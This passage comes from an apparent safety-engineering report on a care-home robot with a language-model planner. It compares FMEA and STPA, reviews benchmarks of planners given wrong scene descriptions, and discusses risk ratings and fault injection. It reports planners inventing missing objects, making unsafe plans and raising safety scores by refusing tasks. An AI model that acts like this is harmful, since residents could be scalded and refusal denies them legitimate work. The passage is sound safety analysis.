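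The hob in the dining room shows what each method finds more easily. The STPA led to a rule that the robot must rely only on a recent observation of the hob. The rule depends on the time stamp, but nothing in the first pass of the analysis prompts the analyst to check the software that writes it. An analyst using FMEA needs no insight to consider a wrong time stamp, because the time stamp is one of the eight fields and "wrong" is one of the failure modes.

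The FMEA has no row for the case where the robot puts the tray on the hob just after switching it off, which the analyst found in the third step of the STPA. The entry "hob: off" is correct, as are its position, confidence value and time stamp, and the scene description has no temperature field that could be wrong. If the designers then add a temperature field, the FMEA gains a ninth item with its own failure modes.

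## What language planners do when the scene description is wrong

In the FMEA worksheet, the effect of each error on the plan remains a prediction until engineers run the planner and see what it does.

Few published experiments directly test how a language planner responds to a wrong scene description. Two change the scene information the planner receives. Three others give the planner correct text or camera images and check whether its answers are safe. The care-home robot's designers need both kinds of result, because better perception helps little if the planner ignores a danger listed in the scene description.

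### Missing and invented objects

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested what happens when the instruction and the scene description don't match. Each language model received a household task and a text listing every object with its current state and the states it can take. It had to return goals, such as "clothes in the washing machine", which other software would turn into actions. The prompts came from an existing benchmark based on two simulated home environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The researchers changed them in four ways:

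- They mentioned an absent object in the task, such as a printer that the robot should avoid bumping into (438 prompts).
- They removed an object that the task needs from the scene description (1,260 prompts).
- They replaced object names in the scene description with synonyms, such as "washer" for "washing machine" (438 prompts).
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that nothing the task needs was there (438 prompts).

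Twelve models were given these prompts. The table shows the percentage of absent objects that appeared in the goals for VirtualHome, except in the synonym column, which shows the percentage of old names that the model used instead of the new ones.

| Model | Absent object in task | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 31 | 27 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 46 | 37 | 40 |
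| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 51 | 8 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61 | 37 | 27 | 66 |

The four larger models almost never set a goal for an absent object that the task merely mentioned, but they often added back an object that was missing from the scene description. Reasoning traces from two small models show how this can happen. The task was to do the laundry, and the scene description listed only a table, a cupboard and a plate. Both traces included a statement that the list had no washing machine, then an assumption that there must be one because the task needed it.

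The rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where GPT-4o named 11% of the removed objects. BEHAVIOR's tasks specify simple steps, such as putting a modem under a table, while VirtualHome's leave more for the model to fill in, as "Clear the table" does.

A plan can be wrong even if it names only objects in the scene description. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the scene had only a bathroom and a shower, one model turned on the shower. If the care-home robot's scene description left out the rack, its planner might similarly put the mugs on another flat surface, such as the hob.

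Chakraborty and colleagues also took the larger models' answers that named no absent object and counted how many were refusals or empty plans. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was 66% when the scene was unrelated to the task, but only 6% when a needed object was missing. The 6% looks worse than it is, because the researchers treat refusal as the right answer whenever any needed object is missing. If only the soap is missing, loading the clothes anyway may be sensible.

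The experiment measures how closely a model follows the scene description, since the text doesn't describe a real room. If perception had missed a washing machine that was there, a model that included it anyway would be right about the room, but the test would count this as an error. A planner with a perfect score would rely on the description completely, so it would turn over mug 2 whenever the description listed it as "empty".

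The test doesn't cover the care-home errors. Chakraborty and colleagues did not give any object a false state, and they removed only objects that the correct plan uses, which excludes a resident's hand. They also scored only the goals, so no simulated robot carried them out.

### An outdated position

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, did run the plans, on a simulated arm that had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. Joy compared a language planner, Llama-3, with a script that always produces the same standard steps. Each planner had 75 attempts, with matching starting conditions and faults at four points between perception and motion:

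| Fault | Where it enters | Successes, script | Successes, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Outdated block position | Perception | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Block slips | Gripper | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target out of reach | Arm movement | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Damaged plan text | Planner output | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Outdated position and slip | Perception and gripper | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

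Llama-3 succeeded in 44% of all attempts and the script in 64%. The whole difference comes from the damaged text. Llama-3 writes its plan as text, and when that text was damaged, a checking program rejected it and the arm stayed still. The script doesn't write its plan as text, so the fault didn't affect it. The success rates therefore don't show which planner plans better.

In the other 60 pairs of attempts, the two planners either both succeeded or both failed. Moving one block takes six fixed steps and gives the planner almost nothing to reason about, so Joy goes too far in concluding that the language model has no reasoning deficit under these disturbances.

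The only perception fault was mild. Joy set delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator held only half a second of history when the planner read the scene. All 15 runs therefore had the same delay, which put the block 2.5 cm above its true position. The gripper still grasped the block because it opens to 8 cm and tolerates an error of about 3.5 cm. This result can't be extended to a hob entry that is 12 minutes old.

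The result is still useful for the position row of the FMEA worksheet, where mug 2 stands 4 cm from its listed position. That error would be just outside this gripper's tolerance. The effect of a position error depends on the hardware, so the team can't measure it from the plan alone.

### When the planner has correct information

*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests whether planners deal with dangers that arise during a task. It contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. After every step, a vision-language model receives new camera images and chooses its next skill. A program checks each risk at the step where it matters. For example, a stained plate has to be clean before the robot puts an apple on it, and a check of only the final state would miss the error if the robot wiped the plate afterwards.

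GPT-4o completed 81% of its tasks, but only 34% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safe completion rate, at 42.5%. Every completion rate for the closed models is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests that they were tested on 80 of the 161 scenarios. If so, GPT-4o's 34% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The models were much better at taking precautions after a risky step than before one. GPT-4o met 82% of the conditions that apply afterwards, such as switching off the stove, but only 17% of those that apply beforehand, such as moving an oil bottle away from the stove. Keeping a hot mug away from a resident's hand also applies beforehand.

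When Lu and colleagues listed the safety conditions in the prompt, GPT-4o met 91% of them, compared with 62% when the prompt gave only a general reminder. Asking it to think about the risks first cut its task completion to 54% and left its safe completion at 34%.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding a correct description of the starting scene to the images. Safe completion and the share of precautions taken in time both rose. When the models wrote their own captions, their awareness of risks did not improve. Lu and colleagues regard the correct description as a possible leak, because it can reveal the danger the model is supposed to find. On the care-home robot, however, perception is meant to supply these facts. Since a correct description changed the plans this much, a false one may well do so too, but they did not test this.

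Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, compared text with video more directly. Their benchmark, the second version of ASIMOV, draws on injury reports from US hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos made by a video generator. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92% of the time on average when given the text. On video, GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less. The videos don't show the same scenarios as the text, so some of the gap may come from the video questions being harder.

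Even with written scenarios, the models were worse at judging actions than at recognising risks. The best score for predicting whether an action would reduce or increase the danger was 74%. A planner has to make this kind of judgement each time it chooses a skill.

The models also had to identify the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 25 cm per second travels about 19 cm in that time, so a model with this accuracy could easily stop the arm too late to avoid hitting a hand.

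In a third part, with 164 images, the models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight or temperature. They pointed to a forbidden object in 39% to 75% of cases. To judge temperature, they had to rely on visible signs such as steam or frost. The care-home robot's camera could also detect hot tea only by visible signs such as steam.

*SAFEMIND* (2025), a benchmark of 5,558 instructions with images, uses different types of task to separate perception from planning. In one type, the same harmless instruction comes with a dangerous picture and a safe one, for instance a microwave with and without a cat inside. A second type lists steps that the model must put in a safe order, and a third states a safety rule. GPT-4o's answers were safe for 19% of the dangerous pictures, 61% of the ordering tasks and 90% of the tasks with a stated rule.

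These figures suggest that perception is the weakest stage but don't prove it, because a model may have detected the cat and started the microwave anyway. One test would be to add "there is a cat in the microwave" to the prompt. If the plan becomes safe, the model had probably missed the cat or failed to take it into account, but if the plan stays unsafe, better perception won't help.

A planner can also raise its safety rate by refusing tasks. With ReAct, an agent design that reasons before each action, GPT-4o avoided the danger in 42% of the pictures that showed one. It avoided the danger and also finished the task in only 20%, slightly more than the 18% without ReAct.

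### Old models and missing tests

The five tests differ in where the error lies and in how much of the robot they include:

| Test | Where the error lies | Setting | Models, all now superseded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Mismatch between task and scene description | Text from simulated homes, no actions | 12, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Joy | Outdated position in the scene description; faults further down | Simulated arm | Llama-3 |
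| Lu and colleagues | Planner's use of correct images and text | Simulated homes | 16, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| *SAFEMIND* | Planner's reading of an image, or its planning | Generated images, no simulator | 7, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Jindal and colleagues | Model's judgement of correct text, images or video | No robot or simulator | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller versions |

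None of the five gave a planner a scene in which an object's state was false, such as a full mug listed as empty.

The rates are also a poor guide to a robot built today, since newer models have replaced all the ones tested. A newer model may be less safe. In the first table, Gemini 2.5 Flash put back 51% of the removed objects, compared with 8% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a robot maker that made this upgrade without testing would have made the problem much worse.

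*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark that includes GPT-5.1, which is itself no longer current. It uses 438 videos of household robots doing something unsafe to test vision-language models as safety monitors. The models often missed important objects and had trouble judging when the danger began. Every video contains a hazard, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would get a perfect detection rate, although other measures in the benchmark penalise alarms that come too early. The benchmark tests monitoring, so it doesn't replace a test of the planner with a false scene description.

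### Injecting faults into the care-home planner

The robot's designers can run that test themselves, without a robot, because the scene description is data they can edit. They write a completely correct description of one real scene, such as a table with a full mug, then run the planner on it many times and count the unsafe plans. Then they change only one field, such as mug 2's state from "full" to "empty", and repeat the runs.

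As in the STPA, the team must judge each plan by what is in the room, not by the entry. Each field then has four possible results:

| Plan with the correct description | Plan with the false entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | The planner acts on the error |
| Safe | Safe | Other information, or the planner's habits, prevented the danger |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The planner has a fault of its own |
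| Unsafe | Safe | The error happens to hide a fault in the planner |

A team that skipped the correct description would blame perception for the unsafe plans in the third row.

The plan is a list of named skill calls, so an ordinary program can check it for "turn over mug 2". *SAFEMIND* used a language model as the judge, which is more flexible but makes mistakes. If the judge misses one unsafe plan in five, the true rate of unsafe plans is 25% higher than the rate the team measures.

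The team should also record whether each fault reached the planner. By Joy's formula, the mildest setting for damaged text should have spoiled about 46% of Llama-3's plans, but all five attempts failed. At that rate, five failures out of five would happen only about 2% of the time. Joy doesn't explain the difference, but the damage may have been more frequent than intended.

The team needs only a few runs to test errors that the planner has no way to detect. If nothing else in the prompt suggests that mug 2 is full, the planner will almost certainly accept the false "empty" and turn the mug over. Runs are more useful for errors that the planner could detect from the prompt. The hob entry has an old time stamp, so the team can try ages of five seconds, one minute and 12 minutes, and record when the planner stops putting trays on the hob. The team can also lower mug 2's confidence value from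 0.93 to 0.55 to see whether the planner asks for another view, or add the carer's remark that a resident is still drinking from mug 2 and count how often the planner follows the remark instead of the entry.

The team should then test a few combinations that the FMEA can miss, such as the false "empty" together with the missing hand.

The scene description's eight fields have 38 failure modes in total. Running each one 300 times would produce 11,400 plans. Joy's attempts with Llama-3 on a local computer took 15.8 seconds each on average. At that speed the whole set would take about 50 hours, which is practical even if the team has to repeat it for every new model.

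The result is the chance of an unsafe plan once the error has occurred. To estimate how often residents are at risk, the team also needs to know how often perception makes the error. Suppose the detector lists one full mug in 200 as empty, and the planner turns over 90% of those mugs. The robot would then turn over about one full mug in 222.

### No unsafe plans in 300 runs

If the team runs the planner 300 times and finds no unsafe plan, the true rate of unsafe plans could still be above zero. When each run independently has a probability *p* of producing an unsafe plan, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A planner with a true rate of 1% would therefore pass the 300-run test with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

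Setting the chance at exactly 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If *n* runs produce no unsafe plan, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe plans is about 3/*n*. The team would need about 3,000 such runs to support a bound of 0.1%. A single unsafe plan in the 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

If the 300 runs used correct descriptions and the robot clears 20 tables a day, a 1% bound still allows one unsafe plan every five days on average. If the team tests all 38 failure modes and each has a true rate of 1%, about two of them will, by chance, show no unsafe plans.

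The calculation also fails if the runs are copies of one another. In Joy's tests with a target out of reach, all five repeats at each setting left the block at exactly the same distance from its goal, because the language model always gave its most likely answer and the block positions and physics didn't vary. Repeating a prompt under these conditions, whether five times or 300, gives no more information than running it once, yet Joy calculates confidence intervals as if the repeats were independent.

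Random variation in the planner's answers makes repeated runs on the same table only partly independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tables with ten runs each, and the planner nearly always does the same thing for the same table, the number of independent cases is close to 30 and the bound is about 10%. Using 300 different tables with one run each is better.

The bound holds only for the kinds of scene the team sampled. If 5% of the tables have a tall, opaque mug, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. If none of those 15 leads to an unsafe plan, the test can only show that the rate of unsafe plans for tables with such a mug is below about 18%. If the team took all its scenes from a showroom kitchen with matching glass mugs, the test gives no bound for the care home.

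## Assigning severity to perception errors

The ratings column of the FMEA worksheet is still blank. The severity of a perception error depends on what the planner does with it, so severity is harder to rate than it looks, even though it needs no statistics. For example, listing a full mug as empty causes no harm unless the planner turns the mug over.

### Severity depends on the command

To rate the entry "mug 2: empty", an analyst has to work out which skill calls it permits. Let *s* be the true state of the room, *b* the state in the scene description, and P(*b*) the set of skill calls the planner might make when it receives *b*. The error permits the calls that are in P(*b*) but not in P(*s*). An unsafe call in both sets is a planning fault. If h(*c*, *s*) is the worst credible harm from call *c* in the true state, then:

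severity(*s*, *b*) = the largest h(*c*, *s*) among the calls *c* that the error permits

Leaving out a call has to count as a call here, or the hob that stays on would have no severity.

The rating changes with the instruction, the robot's skills and the people within reach, even when the error stays the same:

| Instruction and setting | Call that the false "empty" permits | Worst credible harm |
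|---|---|---|
| "How many mugs are on the table?" | None | None |
| "Clear the table", residents seated | Turn over mug 2 | Serious scald |
| "Clear the table", residents seated, robot can't turn mugs over | Carry mug 2 at normal speed | Minor scald from splashes |
| "Clear the table", in a locked, empty room | Turn over mug 2 | Tea on the counter |
| "Pour everyone more tea" | Fill mug 2 | Serious scald from the overflow |

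A perception error in the locked room gets a low severity rating only if the lock keeps people out. If residents are just usually elsewhere at that hour, STPA's worst-case clause applies and the error is rated as a serious scald.

"Credible" is harder to define, since an analyst can invent a dangerous plan for almost any error. Leveson notes in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that when consequences are uncertain, worst-case ratings make every event severe, while expected-case ratings may be too optimistic. One workable rule is to treat every planner call as credible unless the robot has no skill for it or ordinary software refuses it. A call's absence from test runs is not enough to exclude it, because even after 300 runs without the call, it could still occur in about 1% of runs.

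Leveson recommends rating hazards instead of failures. Stakeholders rank the losses, and each hazard takes its severity from the losses it can lead to. Analysts then need to consider only the failures that can lead to a hazard, and causes that involve no failure. This avoids a problem she found in an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter's official risk assessment, which rated failures one at a time. A crew may cope with losing the altitude, heading or airspeed display, but may not cope with losing several of them in poor visibility.

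The same thing can happen in the tea table example. When rated alone, the error of a hand missing from the planner's input seems to risk only a bruise. An analyst who starts from H1, hot liquid released where it can reach a person, finds that both the missing hand and the false "empty" can lead to that hazard, and rates the severity of both as a scald.

### The severity scale and the risk graph

FMEA teams usually rate severity from 1 to 10. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) use a scale from "no effect" to "catastrophic" for a hospital workflow in which a learned model marks possible tumours on scans. They give a severity of 8 to a wrong output from an unreliable model, and 10 to doctors misreading the scan because of that output. The ratings are only illustrative, but they show that severity depends on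 how far the analyst follows the chain of effects. For the robot, the analyst should always follow it as far as the resident.

ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard behind the performance levels, has only two grades of severity. It combines them with two further judgements in a risk graph. Exposure is how often, or for how long, people are in the danger zone. Avoidability is whether they could get out of the way. The result is the required performance level of the safety function that deals with the hazard:

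| Injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | Yes, under some conditions | a |
| Slight | Rare | Hardly | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Yes, under some conditions | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Hardly | c |
| Serious | Rare | Yes, under some conditions | c |
| Serious | Rare | Hardly | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Yes, under some conditions | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |

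Hot tea spilled on a frail resident can cause a deep scald. On thin, elderly skin, that can be a "serious" injury, which means one that is fatal or normally does not heal completely. The resident can hardly avoid the tea, because it falls in a fraction of a second and the resident moves slowly. If the analyst judges exposure to be rare, the required level is d, which among other things limits how often the hardware may fail dangerously. The level applies to whatever function keeps hot tea away from residents, so the designers can't meet it just by labelling the detector "d".

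Exposure is the judgement most open to dispute. Under the standard's guidance, exposure counts as "rare" if people are in the danger zone for no more than one-twentieth of the operating time and no more than once every 15 minutes. If the robot works six hours a day and residents sit within reach of hot mugs for 30 minutes of that, the share is one-twelfth, so exposure is frequent and the required performance level rises to e.

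Exposure concerns how often people are where the tea could reach them, not how often the error occurs, so an analyst can't justify "rare" by pointing out that the robot seldom picks up a full mug by mistake. The only good way to justify it is to change the layout or the timetable, for instance by having the robot clear the table after the residents have left.

The other two judgements are firmer. Rating the injury as slight would lower the level from d to b, but the designers would have to show that the tea has cooled, and the robot has no temperature sensor. Rating the harm as avoidable would lower it to c, which might be reasonable in a staff canteen but not here.

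### Components rated as not safety-related

Car makers use a similar table from ISO 26262. It combines severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), which measures how hard it is for the driver or others to prevent the harm. The result is a safety level from A to D, or QM (quality management), which means the component needs no special safety measures. In the version in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, an analyst can get the level by adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D and anything lower gives QM.

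The paper warns against leaving learned components rated QM out of further analysis. It supports this with the example of a car that steers itself on suitable roads while the driver remains responsible. Perception software checks whether the road is suitable, for instance by looking for clear lane markings. If it wrongly accepts a road, the steering function switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel.

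A fault analysis rated this unintended activation as QM because the driver is still in charge. A second analysis, of functional insufficiencies, rated the same event S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) and C2 (normally controllable), which were too high to ignore under ISO 21448. The paper traces the hazard to a problem in what the detector had learned and adds a requirement to confirm the location with different kinds of sensing.

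The example is more an illustration than evidence, because the paper assumes that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance limit. The paper also overstates the gap between the two standards by claiming that there is no hazard under ISO 26262 wherever severity *or* controllability is rated 1. In its own table, an event with severity 1 and the highest ratings for exposure and controllability gets level B. The warning still holds, because a QM rating from a fault analysis means that a *fault* in the component needs no special measures, and the detector in the example had no fault.

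The maker of the care-home robot could make the same mistake with the software that estimates how full a mug is, rating it as not safety-related because a carer supervises the robot. But the carer may be at the other end of the room when the robot tilts the mug.

The paper also lists principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable, including that the automated function should be no more dangerous than a competent human or the system it replaces. A care home could apply this principle by checking its accident book for how often carers spill hot drinks on residents. The comparison would be rough, because staff may not record small spills, but it would give the designers a target that doesn't depend on anyone's rating on a 1-to-10 scale.

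### The risk priority number

Many FMEA teams combine their ratings by multiplication. They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a high detection rating means that the error is hard to detect, and call the product the risk priority number. Here are two rows with illustrative ratings:

| Error | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mug listed as empty | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
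| Spoon listed as a fork | 2 | 7 | 7 | 98 |

The mug's detection rating is 3 on the assumption that the designers have added a rule to weigh each mug before tilting it. A team that works down the list from the highest number would improve cutlery recognition before doing anything more about scalds.

A defender of the method could reply that the spoon error deserves attention because it happens more often and usually goes unnoticed. We can test this reply with the scales used by Mercolli and colleagues. Their occurrence ratings run from under 0.01% to over 5%, a factor of 500, and their detection ratings run from under a 0.01% chance of missing the error to over 20%, a factor of 2,000. If the eight ratings in between divide each range into equal ratios, moving from 3 to 7 covers four of the eight steps, which multiplies the occurrence by √500, about 22, and the chance of missing the error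 by √2,000, about 45.

On these assumptions, undetected spoon errors are about 22 × 45 = 1,000 times as common as undetected mug errors. The product makes them look only 49/9, or about 5.4, times as common. It also understates the difference in severity, since it treats a scald as only four times as bad as a misplaced spoon. The spoon should come first only if a scald is less than 1,000 times as bad. Few care homes would find that hard to judge, but the ratings of 8 and 2 can't settle it because they only rank the two harms.

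The ranking also depends on the number of steps in the scale. If the team merges neighbouring ratings into a five-point scale, the mug becomes 4 × 2 × 2 and the spoon 1 × 4 × 4, so both score 16. Very different errors can also have the same product on the original scale. An error with no effect on anyone (severity 1) scores 72, the same as the full mug, if its other ratings are 8 and 9.

Mercolli and colleagues use the method but question whether simply multiplying the three ratings is meaningful. They add that the ratings are often subjective because reliable data is missing, and that they can vary widely between people.

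### Action priority tables and FMEA-MSR

In 2019, VDA and its American counterpart AIAG published a joint FMEA handbook that replaces the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with action priority. The team still assigns all three ratings, but looks up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for further action. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. Because the table doesn't treat the ratings as quantities, it can keep frequent trivial errors from ever ranking above rare serious ones.

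The table also has drawbacks. It has only three priorities, so many rows of a long worksheet will tie. The team still has to rate occurrence, and an underestimate can move a scald to a lower priority.

The handbook also has a supplement on monitoring and system response, FMEA-MSR, which covers what happens after delivery. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) describes how the team rates how often an error occurs in the customer's operations (F) and how well the product monitors for it (M). The team also considers how the product responds, because a good response can make the effect less severe.

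This fits the robot quite well. Suppose the wrist sensor detects that mug 2 is too heavy to be empty, and the robot puts the mug down and calls a carer. The harm falls from a scald to one mug left on the table. The robot cannot detect the hand behind the teapot before contact, so that error gets the worst monitoring rating and its severity does not change. The team also has to consider this customer's dining room when rating frequency, because a home that serves tea in tall, opaque mugs has a different error frequency from one that uses glass cups.

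VDA points out that FMEA-MSR does not make errors less frequent. It also covers only operating states the team knows about. If nobody thinks of a resident who drinks soup from a mug, the worksheet will not include a monitor for that case.

### Why occurrence is hard to rate

A manufacturer can test thousands of identical valves and count how many stick. VDA observes that software has no reliable failure probabilities of this kind, so in most cases its risk cannot be estimated quantitatively. Developers of learned perception do measure error rates, but those rates describe only the set of images used in the test.

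On the occurrence scale above, the detector's average error rate of 1% would rate about 7, but its 20% error rate for tall, opaque mugs would rate 10. The rating in the worksheet therefore depends on which mugs the home uses, and it may change when the home buys new crockery or the maker retrains the detector.

Leveson goes further, arguing that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system. Engineers usually build a new system because the old one no longer suffices, so the old system's records are little help in estimating likelihood for the new one. Even if the design stays the same, people change how they use it. For example, a care home may buy the robot to clear tables and a year later ask it to serve soup.

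People are also poor at guessing likelihood without data. Leveson draws on the work of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to explain that people tend to conclude an event won't happen if they can't easily think of how it might. In an FMEA meeting, an engineer who has never thought about opaque mugs would probably give the false "empty" a low occurrence rating for that reason alone.

Leveson's main evidence comes from two comparisons by her own group. The official Black Hawk assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was duplicated and the software rigorously developed. But duplicating hardware doesn't protect against design errors, and rigorously developed software can still be missing a requirement. According to Leveson, the STPA found realistic and relatively likely ways for all the failures dismissed as improbable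 to occur.

In the other comparison, the operators of a naval vessel relied on the official assessment of its positioning system and ignored the STPA. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, and Leveson writes that the cause "sounds like" one that the STPA had identified. The two cases show that a team can rate an event "improbable" just because it didn't think of a cause. Leveson, who invented STPA, chose both cases and calls the evidence anecdotal, so it can't establish how often official ratings are wrong.

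### Ranking STPA results without likelihood

STPA leaves out likelihood. One objection is that a team with a long list of results then can't tell where to start. In *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger (2024) writes from experience that an STPA can produce hundreds or even thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, all of which appear equally important.

Leveson and Thomas reply in the STPA handbook that every result traces to a loss, so a team can rank the results by ranking the losses. This hardly helps with the care-home robot, because all seven unsafe control actions found earlier, from the overturned mug to the unattended hob, can injure someone and would share the top rank. The team could split the loss "injury" into permanent and temporary injuries, which would move a bruised hand down the list, but the scald and the fire would still rank equally.

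Leveson's other reply is to replace likelihood with the strength of the controls that designers could apply to each cause. She suggests four levels. This is how some causes from the dining room might fit them:

| Strength of control | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance | The planner relies on an old hob entry to put down a tray: take away the skill that puts things on the hob |
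| 2. Design can make the cause rarer or control it | The camera views mugs only from the side: add a view from above |
| 3. The robot or its users can detect the error and limit the harm | The detector lists a full mug as empty: weigh the mug before tilting it |
| 4. Only training and procedures are available | A carer assumes that the robot will turn off the hob: train the carer |

Among causes of equally severe harm, those at level 4 would count as the most likely to cause trouble and those at level 1 as the least likely. A team can use this ranking before the design is finished, when no error rates are available yet. It also applies in the same way to software, hardware and people.

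However, the strength of a control doesn't determine how often an error happens. Two causes at level 3 may differ a hundredfold in frequency yet rank the same. Leveson acknowledges that her four levels may be too simple and that she is assuming a link between controls and likelihood. She argues that this is still better than applying old hardware failure rates to a new system or making up probabilities. That seems right for a new detector in a new building. Once the robot has worked in the home for some months, the maker should take into account its records of which errors occurred.

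Leveson also describes a more elaborate version, used for NASA to compare hundreds of designs for crewed space missions. Experts rated the worst loss from each hazard and the cost, difficulty and effectiveness of reducing it. A program then used weighted averages to combine these ratings into one number per design. This avoids guessing probabilities, but it again does arithmetic on ratings that only express an order, so the choice of scale could affect the result.

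Berger instead adds a risk priority number to STPA. For each unsafe control action, the analysts multiply three ratings from 1 to 5: severity, how little time there is to respond, and how poorly they understand the action. They can then drop the actions with low products before writing loss scenarios. For each scenario for the remaining actions, they multiply the action's product by two more ratings, likelihood and how poorly they understand the scenario.

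Giving poorly understood actions a higher rating makes sense for a language planner, whose behaviour is often uncertain. But multiplying the ratings has the same flaw as before, and here it can exclude serious hazards from the analysis. Suppose the team rates the unattended hob 5 for severity, 1 for time, because a fire takes a while to develop, and 1 for understanding, which gives a product of 5. A dropped spoon rated 1 for severity, 3 for time and 2 for understanding scores 6. If the team analyses only hazards that score 6 or more, it will exclude the fire but include the spoon.

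Berger also found that the ratings save little work, because the team has to estimate them instead of writing scenarios. She sees the benefit later, when the results influence the design. It would be safer to use the ratings to decide which actions to analyse first, while still analysing every action that can seriously injure someone.

### Open-ended instructions

All these methods start from a list of things the robot does. But a carer can ask a language-planned robot for almost anything, and each new request can change the severity of a known perception error.

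*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to generate hazards automatically from the instruction. It begins with a short scenario, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. A program picks out the key terms and matches each one to physical properties in a rule base written by experts. For example, it matches "child" to sudden, unpredictable movement and "delivery" to the need to keep the load steady. A language model then works out how these factors could hurt someone, either singly or in combinations of two or three.

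In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot and the robot makes an emergency stop. The robot doesn't hit the child, but the soup sloshes out of the bowl and scalds the child. ARGOS then retrieves the robot's physical limits and relevant passages from ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and writes a requirement that limits how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot. An analyst who rated "child not detected" only as a collision risk might overlook that detecting the child can also lead to a scald.

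Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared ARGOS with a plain prompt and with a prompt that made the same model reason through the physics step by step. Three people with a technical background in safety-critical systems scored a sample of 108 scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Physically realistic | Finds rare risks | Useful for writing requirements |
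|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.97 | 6.43 | 6.49 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.34 | 5.29 | 5.46 |
| ARGOS | 7.94 | 7.26 | 7.34 |

The model found fewer rare risks with the step-by-step prompt than with the plain one. In a scenario about delivering hot water, its step-by-step answer repeated the danger of slipping six times. More reasoning evidently didn't make up for missing facts about the objects.

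ARGOS's lead over the plain prompt is less certain than it looks in the table, because the scores vary a lot. If the reviewers scored 36 scenarios for each method, the lead of 0.83 points for rare risks is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead of almost two points over the step-by-step prompt is much less likely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, whose scores were about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers'. Only this judge scored the finished requirements. It gave the complete system 7.97 overall, against 7.85 without the passages from the standard and 7.38 for a plain prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from the physical properties, and the standard added little.

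ARGOS still needs experts, and Chen and colleagues intend it to assist them. They describe building the rule base as a one-time effort, but it can supply only the properties written into it. If nobody wrote down that some mugs are opaque, ARGOS has no basis for suggesting that a camera might miss the tea inside. ARGOS lists hazards and requirements but doesn't rate the severity of the hazards, so a person must still do that.

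A robot with ready-made skills can carry out a request only by calling those skills, so open-ended requests may also be less of a problem than Chen and colleagues suggest. They argue that such requests create an effectively infinite set of functions, which methods that start from a fixed list cannot handle. But with 12 skills and 15 dangerous properties, such as hot, sharp or breakable, an analyst has 180 pairs to check, whatever the carer says. This list would still miss dangers that need several calls in a particular order, though a program like ARGOS could help to find them. The argument is stronger for robots that use a vision-language-action model, which has no list of skills.

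ARGOS has a more basic limitation for perception errors because it has no camera input yet and assumes the scenario text is true. If it received the care-home robot's scene description, it would look up the properties of an empty mug, which are unlikely to include scalding. The analyst would have to enter the true state, a mug full of hot tea, and add the false description of it as "empty" as a separate risk factor.

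## Checks on the scene description and the plan before the robot moves

Once the designers know which errors can scald someone, they need checks that stop the robot from acting on those errors. A check can examine the scene description, the plan or the motion command. At any of these stages, it helps against a wrong belief only if it uses information that doesn't contain the same error.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

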